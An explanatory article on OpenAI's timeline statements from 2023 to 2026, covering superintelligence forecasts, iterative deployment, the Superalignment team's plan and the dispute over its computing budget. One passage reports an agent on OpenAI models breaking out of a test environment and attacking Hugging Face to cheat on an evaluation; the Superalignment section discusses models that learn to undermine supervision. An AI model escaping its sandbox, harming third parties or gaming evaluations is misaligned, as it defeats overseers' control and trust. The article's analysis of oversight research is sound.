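# OpenAI's timeline statements, from "superintelligence this decade" to target dates for an automated AI researcher

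## Background on OpenAI's dated claims and its policy of gradual release

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders announced it in December 2015, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit foundation governs the company. Since 2023, OpenAI's leaders have repeatedly given dates for the arrival of AI far beyond human ability, for making such AI safe, and for AI systems that do AI research. Over the same period, they have held that the world should encounter advanced AI gradually, through successive releases, so that people and institutions can adjust.

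Most of these statements came from Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. Pachocki took over that post in 2024 from Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, who helped write the earliest of the dated claims.

### The basic terms

In February 2023, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". It has since used the term more loosely. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. When asked in a livestream that autumn when AGI would happen, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" and instead gave a date for an AI that does research, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

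OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Sutskever and their co-founder Greg Brockman, uses "superintelligence" to mean "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". Its most concrete description is of AI that exceeds expert skill in most domains and carries out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations. An outsider could not use that description to test whether a system qualifies, and this problem affects every forecast of superintelligence.

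Takeoff is the period, slow or fast, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In its February 2023 statement, OpenAI called a slower takeoff "easier to make safe", but said that even a transition that started slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", though daily life had changed little so far.

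One reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of building their more capable successors. A model writes code and runs experiments that would otherwise occupy human researchers, so better training methods come sooner and the next model can take on more of the research. Altman reasoned that if AI allowed a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". He called the situation in 2025 "a larval version" of the process, since no AI system was rewriting itself without people. RSI is a matter of degree, and much of the argument about OpenAI's dates is about how far the company has progressed toward full RSI.

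Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, divides it into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment concerns whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment is deeper and concerns whether the AI holds to broad principles and acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are unlike anything in its training. Superintelligence makes both harder. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique, trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, so it depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. People may not be able to do that for a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI's leaders hope that AI systems will help with alignment, which is one reason they give for wanting an automated researcher.

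### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's name for its release policy is iterative deployment. The company puts out a series of gradually stronger systems instead of working in private until one very powerful system is ready. As a prescription for how AI should enter the world, the policy has two parts:

- Developers learn from use. People put a released model to purposes, and break it in ways, that laboratory tests did not anticipate, and the developers carry the lessons into the next model.
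- Society gets time to adapt. Each release gives the public, employers and lawmakers a little more experience of the technology while the stakes are still fairly low.

By February 2023, OpenAI had set out both parts of its case for gradual release. It wanted to learn from "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", and hoped to minimise situations in which the world has only one chance to get things right. It also argued that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", because people, policymakers and institutions would have time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

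OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, tied its policy of gradual release to a view of how AI develops. The company had once pictured AGI as a single moment when systems that solved toy problems would become world-changing. On that view, it made sense to practice by treating current systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. The company had since come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of systems. If progress is continuous, OpenAI argued, the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", and releases also "give society time to adapt to changes". It therefore concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

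The case for gradual release is weaker if abilities jump suddenly, because experience with the last model would then be a poor guide to the next. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Altman has expressed no such caution about the policy's record, and in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) he counted it among the company's best decisions ever.

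OpenAI has always made its policy of gradual release conditional. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for instance because deployment empowered malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race. In 2025 it listed alternatives to full release, such as limiting a model to trusted users or releasing tools that an AI has developed but not the AI itself.

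Gradual release depends on the pace of development as well as the frequency of releases. A company could release a new model every month and still leave society no time to adapt if each model made the rules written for the last one inadequate. OpenAI's leaders have therefore also written about pace. The February 2023 statement said that slowing down might be important "to give society enough time to adapt", even where alignment did not require it. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace".

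AI that does AI research complicates the policy of gradual release, because a company's own staff may use a model before the public does, or instead of the public, a practice known as internal deployment. The developers still learn from it, but society adapts to very little because few people outside the company have seen the system work. OpenAI partly conceded this in *Research acceleration* (2026), where it argued that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside the laboratories.

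### Forecasts, targets and commitments

OpenAI's dated statements are forecasts, targets or commitments. A forecast is a statement about what will or may happen, whoever brings it about. A target is a date by which OpenAI says it aims to have built or solved something, while acknowledging that it may fail. A commitment is a promise to act in a certain way or to spend certain resources. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, contains one of each and announced a new team to work on aligning superintelligence.

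The forecast was that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". It would come true if any company or country built superintelligence in that time. If none did, the forecast would still not be refuted, because it claimed only that arrival was possible. When a forecaster instead calls an event "almost certain" by a given year and it does not happen, that counts heavily against the forecaster.

The target was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which means by July 2027. OpenAI called this "incredibly ambitious" and said that success was not guaranteed. Missing a target need not show bad faith or bad judgement, but a target does need a definition of success and somebody to apply it. OpenAI supplied both in a footnote, which said that solving the problem would include giving evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety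 community. For a later target, an automated research intern, the company relied on its own measurements.

OpenAI committed to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over four years. A company largely controls whether it keeps such a promise, so scientific difficulty is no excuse for breaking it. But the terms have to be clear enough to check, and one person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment.

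A statement's wording determines which kind it is, and the same date can appear in more than one kind. In October 2025, Altman gave March 2028 as OpenAI's goal for a true automated AI researcher. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki kept that project among the company's main goals, but their claim about March 2028 was a forecast, and a milder one than the earlier goal. They described an "internal belief" that by then AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the research, in tandem with OpenAI's own staff.

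### The main dated claims

The dates come from different settings, and some carry more of the company's authority than others. Altman published several on his personal blog, including the one in *The Intelligence Age* (2024). Others are in official company posts such as OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). Altman and Pachocki gave the research targets on a livestream in October 2025, which TechCrunch covered in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. Fortune (2026) and Outlook Business covered Altman's speech at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In the table, "research intern" means a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, and "AI researcher" means one that can complete larger projects autonomously. Words in quotation marks are the speakers' own, including their hedges.

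| Date said | What the date is for | Date given | Type of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023, OpenAI | AI that exceeds expert skill in most domains and is as productive as one of the largest corporations | Within ten years ("conceivable") | Forecast |
| 5 July 2023, OpenAI | Superintelligence | "This decade" ("could") | Forecast |
| 5 July 2023, OpenAI | Solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | Within four years | Target |
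| 5 July 2023, OpenAI | Spending 20% of the computing power secured to date on that problem | Over four years | Commitment |
| 23 September 2024, Altman | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" ("possible") | Forecast |
| March 2025, OpenAI | Start of AGI's transformative impact | "Within a few years" ("expect") | Forecast |
| 10 June 2025, Altman | Systems that can figure out novel insights | 2026 ("likely") | Forecast |
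| 10 June 2025, Altman | Robots that can do tasks in the real world | 2027 ("may") | Forecast |
| 28 October 2025, TechCrunch | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Target |
| 28 October 2025, TechRadar | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target |
| 28 October 2025, TechCrunch | Superintelligence (Pachocki) | Less than a decade away ("possible") | Forecast |
| 6 November 2025, OpenAI | AI capable of very small discoveries | 2026 ("expect") | Forecast |
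| 6 November 2025, OpenAI | AI capable of more significant discoveries | 2028 and beyond ("pretty confident") | Forecast |
| 11 December 2025, OpenAI | Superintelligence (Altman) | Within ten more years ("almost certain") | Forecast |
| February 2026, Fortune | Early versions of true superintelligence | "A couple of years away" ("may") | Forecast |
| February 2026, Outlook Business | More of the world's intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | End of 2028 ("could") | Forecast |
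| 8 June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | AI systems doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research | March 2028 ("may") | Forecast |
| 6 September 2026, OpenAI | Automated research intern | September 2026 (declared reached) | Target |
| 6 September 2026, OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (repeated) | Target |

### How soon and how gradually

OpenAI's dates for advanced AI are compatible in principle with iterative deployment, its policy of releasing AI gradually. Powerful AI could arrive early and still arrive in small steps, and OpenAI has argued that an early start makes small steps more likely. The dates and the policy conflict when the steps become too large, or follow one another too quickly, for people to adjust.

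Rapid progress threatens society's ability to adapt to gradual releases more than developers' ability to learn from them. Developers can learn a lot from a model in the weeks after its release, while a legislature or a profession may need years to respond to it. OpenAI's target dates for the research intern and the AI researcher are only eighteen months apart. If these systems work as OpenAI hopes, progress after that could be even faster.

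In November 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that if superintelligence developed and spread at a speed humanity has not seen before, society might be unable to adapt in the "normal way". The following September the company published figures on how AI was speeding up its research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman went further and called for limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", limits that could rise as safety measures and human capabilities improve. It is unclear whether OpenAI can keep to its dates and still leave society the time to understand, regulate and adjust that it considered necessary in 2023.

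## Forecasts of superintelligence from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's earliest dated forecast of very powerful AI does not make clear whether the date is for AGI or superintelligence. On 22 May 2023, OpenAI called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The post is about superintelligence, but the sentence with the date does not contain the word. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), a newsletter critique from the same week, interpreted the ambiguity as intentional and considered AGI by 2033 the more reasonable reading, because ten years was too soon for superintelligence "even by optimists' standards". The wording allows that reading, since many copies of an expert-level system might together match a corporation's output without any one copy being far beyond AGI.

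Six weeks later, on 5 July 2023, OpenAI wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but "could arrive this decade". In the same post, it set a four-year goal for aligning such a system. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it was planning around superintelligence rather than AGI because it had "a lot of uncertainty" about how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, so it chose the harder problem. "This decade" can therefore be read partly as a planning assumption, since a team preparing for a danger has good reason to prepare for the earliest realistic date, even if it expects the danger later. By December 2023, according to TechSpot in 2024, the company was again using a longer period and said that superintelligence was possible within the next ten years.

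On 23 September 2024, Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age*: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)" (quoted in Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). He added that "it may take longer", but was "confident we'll get there". He was therefore confident that superintelligence would arrive eventually, but described the timeline only as possible. Morris calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days is just short of fourteen. Futurism stretched "a few" to as many as eight thousand days, which would end in August 2046.

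### Altman's essays and remarks of 2025

Altman's first essay of 2025, "Reflections", sounded more certain but gave no date for superintelligence. In the essay, which VentureBeat (2025) dated to 5 January, Altman was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Time reported that OpenAI was beginning to turn its attention to superintelligence. The two outlets used different OpenAI definitions of AGI. VentureBeat used the company's wording of February 2023, and Time used "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet one definition and fail the other, so the "traditional" understanding was less settled than Altman's sentence implied. The essay made one near-term forecast, quoted by Windows Central, that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies".

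About two weeks later, according to Fortune (2025), Altman told enthusiasts to cut their expectations "100x". OpenAI staff had been posting teasers about new models, and some enthusiasts had concluded that the company had already built AGI.

A month later, in *Three Observations*, Altman suggested that in 2035 any one person should be able to draw on intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025. He again described what a future year might be like without setting a threshold that a system would have to pass.

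*The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, gives more dates than any of the other essays. The singularity is the point at which AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and "close to building digital superintelligence". He predicted that systems that can figure out novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. He expected one person to be able to get much more done in 2030 than in 2020, and found it hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. Altman also argued that the singularity "happens bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine. If so, superintelligence will have no identifiable day of arrival, which makes any predicted date harder to check.

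Later in 2025, OpenAI's forecasts appeared in interviews and company statements. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026) that Altman had forecast in 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence in every field by 2030. Pachocki said in October that superintelligence was "possible" within about ten years, and Altman said in December that it was "almost certain" in about that time, the strongest wording in the series.

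### The statements of 2026

At the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman brought the date much closer, suggesting that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He cited the pace of progress over the previous year. Outlook Business quoted him as saying that AI had gone in that time from struggling with high school mathematics to doing "research-level mathematics" and deriving new results in theoretical physics.

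By July, Altman was speaking of the singularity in the present tense. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the Relentless podcast, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not support Altman's claim, because the agent was still pursuing a task people had set and OpenAI could still shut it down. Jackson would expect a singularity to include AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself.

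Pachocki made a more technical forecast on 22 November 2026, in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each piece of text x in a test set, the model assigns a probability to the piece that actually comes next, and log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on OpenAI's current evaluation data, where a lower number means better prediction. A model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. That drop of 0.06 to 0.08 is about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He also thought an "avalanche"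 of fundamental advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, was conceivable as soon as 2027. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, described the expected cause as AI-driven research.

This forecast improves on the earlier ones by tying abilities to a number that a company can measure. Outsiders still cannot test it without the evaluation data, and "transformative" is no better defined than "superintelligence".

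In his two most recent statements, Altman again described superintelligence as still to come. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and Brockman wrote of choices to make "as we look ahead to superintelligence". On a podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on 6 December, Altman sided with people in San Francisco who believe that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. He gave no date. According to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, he could not make a confident prediction even about 2029 in the same interview.

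### The forecasts on one calendar

The table sorts the forecasts by the date each period ends. It gives three readings of "a few thousand days", all counted from 23 September 2024.

| End of the period | Forecast | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| About February 2028 | Early versions of true superintelligence (Altman, February 2026) | "may" |
| 31 December 2029 | Superintelligence "this decade" (OpenAI, July 2023) | "could" |
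| 16 March 2030 | Superintelligence in 2,000 days (Altman, September 2024) | "possible" |
| 2030 | AI ahead of people in every field (Altman, 2025, as IT之家 recalled it) | None reported |
| 10 December 2032 | Superintelligence in 3,000 days (Altman, September 2024) | "possible" |
| 22 May 2033 | AI above expert level in most domains, with a large corporation's output (OpenAI, May 2023) | "conceivable" |
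| December 2033 | Superintelligence within ten years (OpenAI, December 2023, as TechSpot recalled it) | "could" |
| October 2035 | Superintelligence in less than a decade (Pachocki, October 2025) | "possible" |
| 11 December 2035 | Superintelligence within ten more years (Altman, December 2025) | "almost certain" |
| 2 June 2038 | Superintelligence in 5,000 days (Altman, September 2024) | "possible" |

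"This decade" and "a few thousand days" barely overlap. When Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, 1,925 days of the 2020s remained, so even the shortest reading of "a few thousand days", 2,000 days, extends 75 days past the end of 2029. If the decade runs from 2021 to 2030, the overlap is nine and a half months, from March to December 2030. If "a few" means at least three, there is no overlap under either definition of the decade.

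OpenAI's expected date for superintelligence appears to have slipped by a few years between July 2023 and September 2024 and then jumped forward in 2026, but the hedges in its statements make this hard to establish. The statements up to December 2025 are compatible with one fixed view. A forecaster who always put the chance of superintelligence at 20% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 95% by the end of 2035 could honestly have said in 2023 that it "could arrive this decade", in 2024 that it was "possible" in 3,000 days, and in 2025 that it was "almost certain" within ten years. Someone whose expectations had swung widely could have said the same things, so these statements cannot show that the expected date moved.

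The second ten-year forecast came two and a half years after the first, so its end date moved from May 2033 to December 2035. The wording also changed from "conceivable" to "almost certain", a large increase in confidence for a fairly small extension. Without that change, the date would seem only to keep receding.

The February 2026 forecast is the best evidence of a real change, since the date it gives is two years before the earliest reading of "a few thousand days". But it predicts "early versions" of superintelligence, which is a lower bar than superintelligence, and Altman did not explain how much lower. The remarks about the singularity don't help date his predictions. Taken literally, they mean humanity was past the event horizon in June 2025, in the singularity in July 2026 and on the eve of it in December 2026. These claims are inconsistent as forecasts and are better understood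 as expressions of how fast things felt.

### Scoring the forecasts that have come due

No forecast of superintelligence has reached the end of its period, and most would be hard to score even then. In May 2023, OpenAI called it "conceivable" that the AI it described would exist within ten years, but it gave no probability, so any score depends on the number the reader supplies. A common method is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If no such AI exists by May 2033, reading "conceivable" as 5% gives a score of 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. Reading it as 50% gives 0.25, the same as a coin toss.

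Altman's claim about the world's intellectual capacity has a firm date, the end of 2028, but there is no agreed way to measure the intellectual capacity of people or of data centres, let alone to compare them.

The smaller forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are easier to judge. The forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce was half right. By June of that year, Altman could write that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had arrived, and few people who used them to write software would disagree. The change in what companies produce seems to have come later. In December 2026, according to Sanders, Altman gave the example of startups in which two or three founders run a huge fleet of agents, which he said was not possible at that scale even a year earlier.

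Altman predicted that systems able to figure out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026. At the time, Digital Watch's *Sam Altman predicts AI will discover new ideas* described experts as cautious about whether AI could achieve true scientific insight. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the prediction bold, depending on how one read its hedges and terms. A generous judge could have counted almost any new idea from a chatbot as a novel insight, but the results of 2026 were strong enough that the definition hardly matters.

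Two of OpenAI's results in mathematics show this:

- **The unit distance conjecture.** In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any ε above zero it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's AI disproved this. For some fixed ε, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with more unit distances than the conjecture allows.
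- **Matrix multiplication.** The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the final answer to be 2. OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The proof covers both a faster method and the impossibility of a better exponent.

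These results also settle the 2026 part of a forecast that OpenAI published on 6 November 2025. OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. It said that its research progress appeared to indicate this, but that it could be wrong. The prediction for 2026 came true but was far too modest, since the discoveries included the answer to a central question about the speed of computation. The forecast was about AI in general, so rivals' work counts as well. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Landymore wrote that this had thrown the mathematical world into disarray.

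The second part of the forecast is literally correct, since systems that make significant discoveries in 2026 will presumably still be able to in 2028, but it was wrong as a guide to timing. OpenAI published its faster matrix multiplication method in October 2026, about fifteen months before the start of 2028. Anyone who relied on the forecast would have allowed about two years between the small discoveries and the significant ones, but both came within one year. For a policy that depends on giving society time, predicting a date that is too late does more damage than predicting one that is too early, because people who trusted the forecast have less time than they thought.

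### The charge of hype

Critics have long argued that statements like these are mainly marketing. TechSpot pointed out that Altman wrote of "a few thousand days" while OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $6.5 billion, and suggested that the funding round might have prompted the post. IT之家 noted that the company was preparing to go public when Altman announced in July 2026 that the singularity had come. *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (Ars Technica, 2026) described many of Altman's statements as more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future.

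The vagueness is useful to someone with something to sell, because "a few thousand days" sounds like a countdown but commits the speaker to nothing before the 2030s. The Algorithmic Bridge had made a similar point about the first forecast in 2023, that naming ten years gave superintelligence an air of urgency even if the ten years referred to something else. Quiroz-Gutierrez added that if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat each new ability as further evidence that it has begun. The claim is then almost impossible to refute, because the normality of daily life doesn't count against it.

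A financial motive is a reason to check a forecast, but it does not make the forecast false. There is also some evidence that OpenAI's statements are sincere. The Algorithmic Bridge criticized Altman as overconfident but accepted that he was honest, because he had written about the dangers of superintelligence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed and when he had nothing at stake. Statements that put the company at a disadvantage also deserve more weight than ones that attract money, and Pachocki's post on perplexity is one example. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing them despite the real disadvantage to itself.

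Altman's call for limits on superintelligence is weaker evidence. Such limits could hold back OpenAI's own products, but warning that a product may become too powerful is also a way to advertise it. The idea was not new either. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had suggested an agreed cap on how fast the abilities of the most advanced AI could grow each year.

The 2026 record is the strongest evidence against the charge of hype. A company that habitually exaggerates should err by promising too much too soon, but OpenAI promised too little on discoveries, the one subject where it gave a rough size for the result and a date that has come due. It may have deliberately made a forecast it could easily meet, though a company seeking investment in late 2025 had little to gain from telling investors that significant discoveries were more than two years away. The simpler explanation is that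 its researchers did not foresee how fast the work would go. That counts against dismissing the forecasts, but it also limits how much anyone should rely on them, because insiders who could see unreleased models and the results of their own experiments were still wrong about the following year.

Success in mathematics is also only partial evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because superintelligence would have to be far more capable than people in other fields too. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof and a system can make thousands of attempts without physical experiments. Altman expects the next big advances to come in biology and medicine, but Sanders reported that he conceded on the December podcast that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up fields where experiments are slow and data is limited. In September 2026, Insilico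 Medicine announced that the first patient had received rentosertib, a treatment for a progressive lung disease that the company created with generative AI. The trial needs 320 patients and will take 52 weeks, no matter how quickly the AI did its part.

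## The four-year Superalignment goal

OpenAI believed superintelligence could arrive within the decade and needed a way to control it before then. On 5 July 2023 the company admitted that it had no such method and announced the Superalignment team to find one within four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, wrote the announcement and led the team. Most of OpenAI's existing alignment researchers joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

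OpenAI did not explain why it chose four years, but it had a clear reason to finish before 2030. It expected human supervision to fail for systems much smarter than people, so it needed a new method before the first such system was built. The July 2027 deadline left about two and a half years until the end of 2029, but the actual margin was less certain because a superintelligence built in 2026 would also have arrived "this decade". OpenAI did not say what it would do if superintelligence arrived before the new method.

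The company said it was optimistic because some ideas had worked in preliminary experiments, its measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. It considered alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited experts who had never worked on it to apply. A deadline makes sense for a machine learning problem, where a team can measure its progress, but OpenAI also wrote that it needed scientific breakthroughs, which no one can schedule.

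### The plan

The team did not intend to align superintelligence directly. It wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI able to do the team's own job, and then give that system most of the remaining work. The idea was not new at OpenAI. AIwire listed training AI to do alignment research as one of three strands of Leike's earlier programme, beside training on human feedback and training AI to help people evaluate other AI. The plan had four steps:

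1. Train the automated researcher. People struggle to grade alignment research, because they may not be able to tell whether a long technical argument is sound. OpenAI planned to have AI systems help with the grading, for example by pointing out errors that a human judge would miss, which researchers call scalable oversight. It also wanted to understand and control generalisation, meaning how a model that has learned from tasks people can check behaves on tasks they cannot.
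2. Validate the result. Automated tools would search for situations in which the model behaves badly, and would look inside the model for signs of trouble that its behaviour does not reveal.
3. Stress-test the whole process. The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them. If the checks miss a fault that researchers planted, there is little reason to trust them with one that arose by accident.
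4. Scale up. OpenAI would run the automated researcher on vast amounts of computing power and "iteratively align superintelligence", with the work on each system preparing the way for a more capable one.

The plan is appealing because people have to align only one system themselves, and that system is about as capable as they are, so they can still check much of its work. But every later step depends on that first system. If it were subtly misaligned, it could produce flawed methods for aligning its successors, and people would find the flaws harder to spot with each generation. OpenAI acknowledged part of this risk in a footnote warning that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. It proposed to address this with validation and stress-testing, but researchers can only plant in test models the kinds of misalignment they already know how to create.

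OpenAI's test of success was convincing the research community, so it could not declare success on its own. But it did not specify which researchers it had to convince, or how many. If it did not reach "a very high level of confidence" in its solutions, it hoped its findings would at least help the company and other researchers plan. A well-documented failure in 2027 would therefore have been a useful warning that the problem was still open.

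### Ten months of work

The team's best-known result came in December 2023. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, wrote that a less powerful AI model successfully controlled a more powerful one in the experiments. The weak model stood in for human supervisors and the strong one for a superintelligence. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on the answers of a model about as good as GPT-2 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than its teacher but well short of its own best. This was encouraging for the first step of the plan because it meant that a capable model can outperform the flawed supervisor it learns from. However, the experiment measured whether the strong model gave correct answers, which a system could do while concealing its aims.

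One person familiar with the work told Kahn that more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of computing power. The team drew on OpenAI's regular budget for chips, which the company reassessed every quarter, and could ask for more capacity between reviews. About six people said that leadership routinely refused those requests, even though the team's total never came close to the promised 20%. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals.

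Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman with Sutskever's support and then had to take him back. Another said the team had been short from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after the board fight, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share.

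Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Two days later he gave his reasons, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". The same day, Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other work a little over a fifth of the way into Superalignment's planned four years.

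### The dispute over the 20%

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment in May. It explained its position that summer, after five senators wrote to Altman asking whether the company still planned to honour its commitment on computing power (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that it would, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Altman added the next day, in a post quoted by NDTV, that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". On that account, OpenAI could refuse the Superalignment team's requests and still meet its commitment.

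The original announcement only partly supports Altman. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute, so it never promised the team all of the computing power. But it did promise the power for superintelligence alignment, and it described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional to that effort. Altman's phrase covers both kinds of work, so OpenAI could count ordinary product safety towards a promise about superintelligence.

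The size of the promise also became less clear. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", while the senators and Altman spoke simply of 20% of its computing resources. The difference is large for a fast-growing company. If OpenAI used ten times as much computing power over the four years as it had secured by July 2023, keeping the original promise in full would take only 2% of the total.

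Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, later put the team's actual share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That could be a tenth of what OpenAI promised or closer to the full amount, depending on what it is a percentage of. There is still strong evidence that the team went short. Kahn's sources, who measured against the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, said that the team received nothing close to 20%. They spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike complained in public of "struggling for compute".

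It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years are not over and it could still provide a large amount of compute at the end. That schedule would even have suited the plan, which needed vast amounts of compute only at the last step. But the team had to reach that step first, and OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

### Where the work went

OpenAI folded the team's research into its other efforts. John Schulman, another co-founder, was to lead the work on risks from more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*. He left for Anthropic, a rival, in August 2024. That month, Fortune (2024) listed him among a group of departing safety researchers that also included Collin Burns, first author of the December 2023 paper.

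The research question changed as well. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman favoured rigorous testing of models in development over theoretical work on how to make much stronger future models safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop", almost the same phrase OpenAI had used in February 2023 to justify gradual release. Testing the next model finds real faults and is easier than aligning one that nobody has built. But it depends on people recognising those faults, and OpenAI had founded Superalignment because it expected that people would eventually be unable to do so.

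Within weeks of the dissolution, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee under Altman. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as having the same charge as the old team, but a committee that reviews decisions cannot replace 25 people doing research. NBC DFW reported later in 2024 that OpenAI had also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, and the company has since split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gave one argument for that last change, which is that a central safety team can become a place where colleagues file warnings without acting on them.

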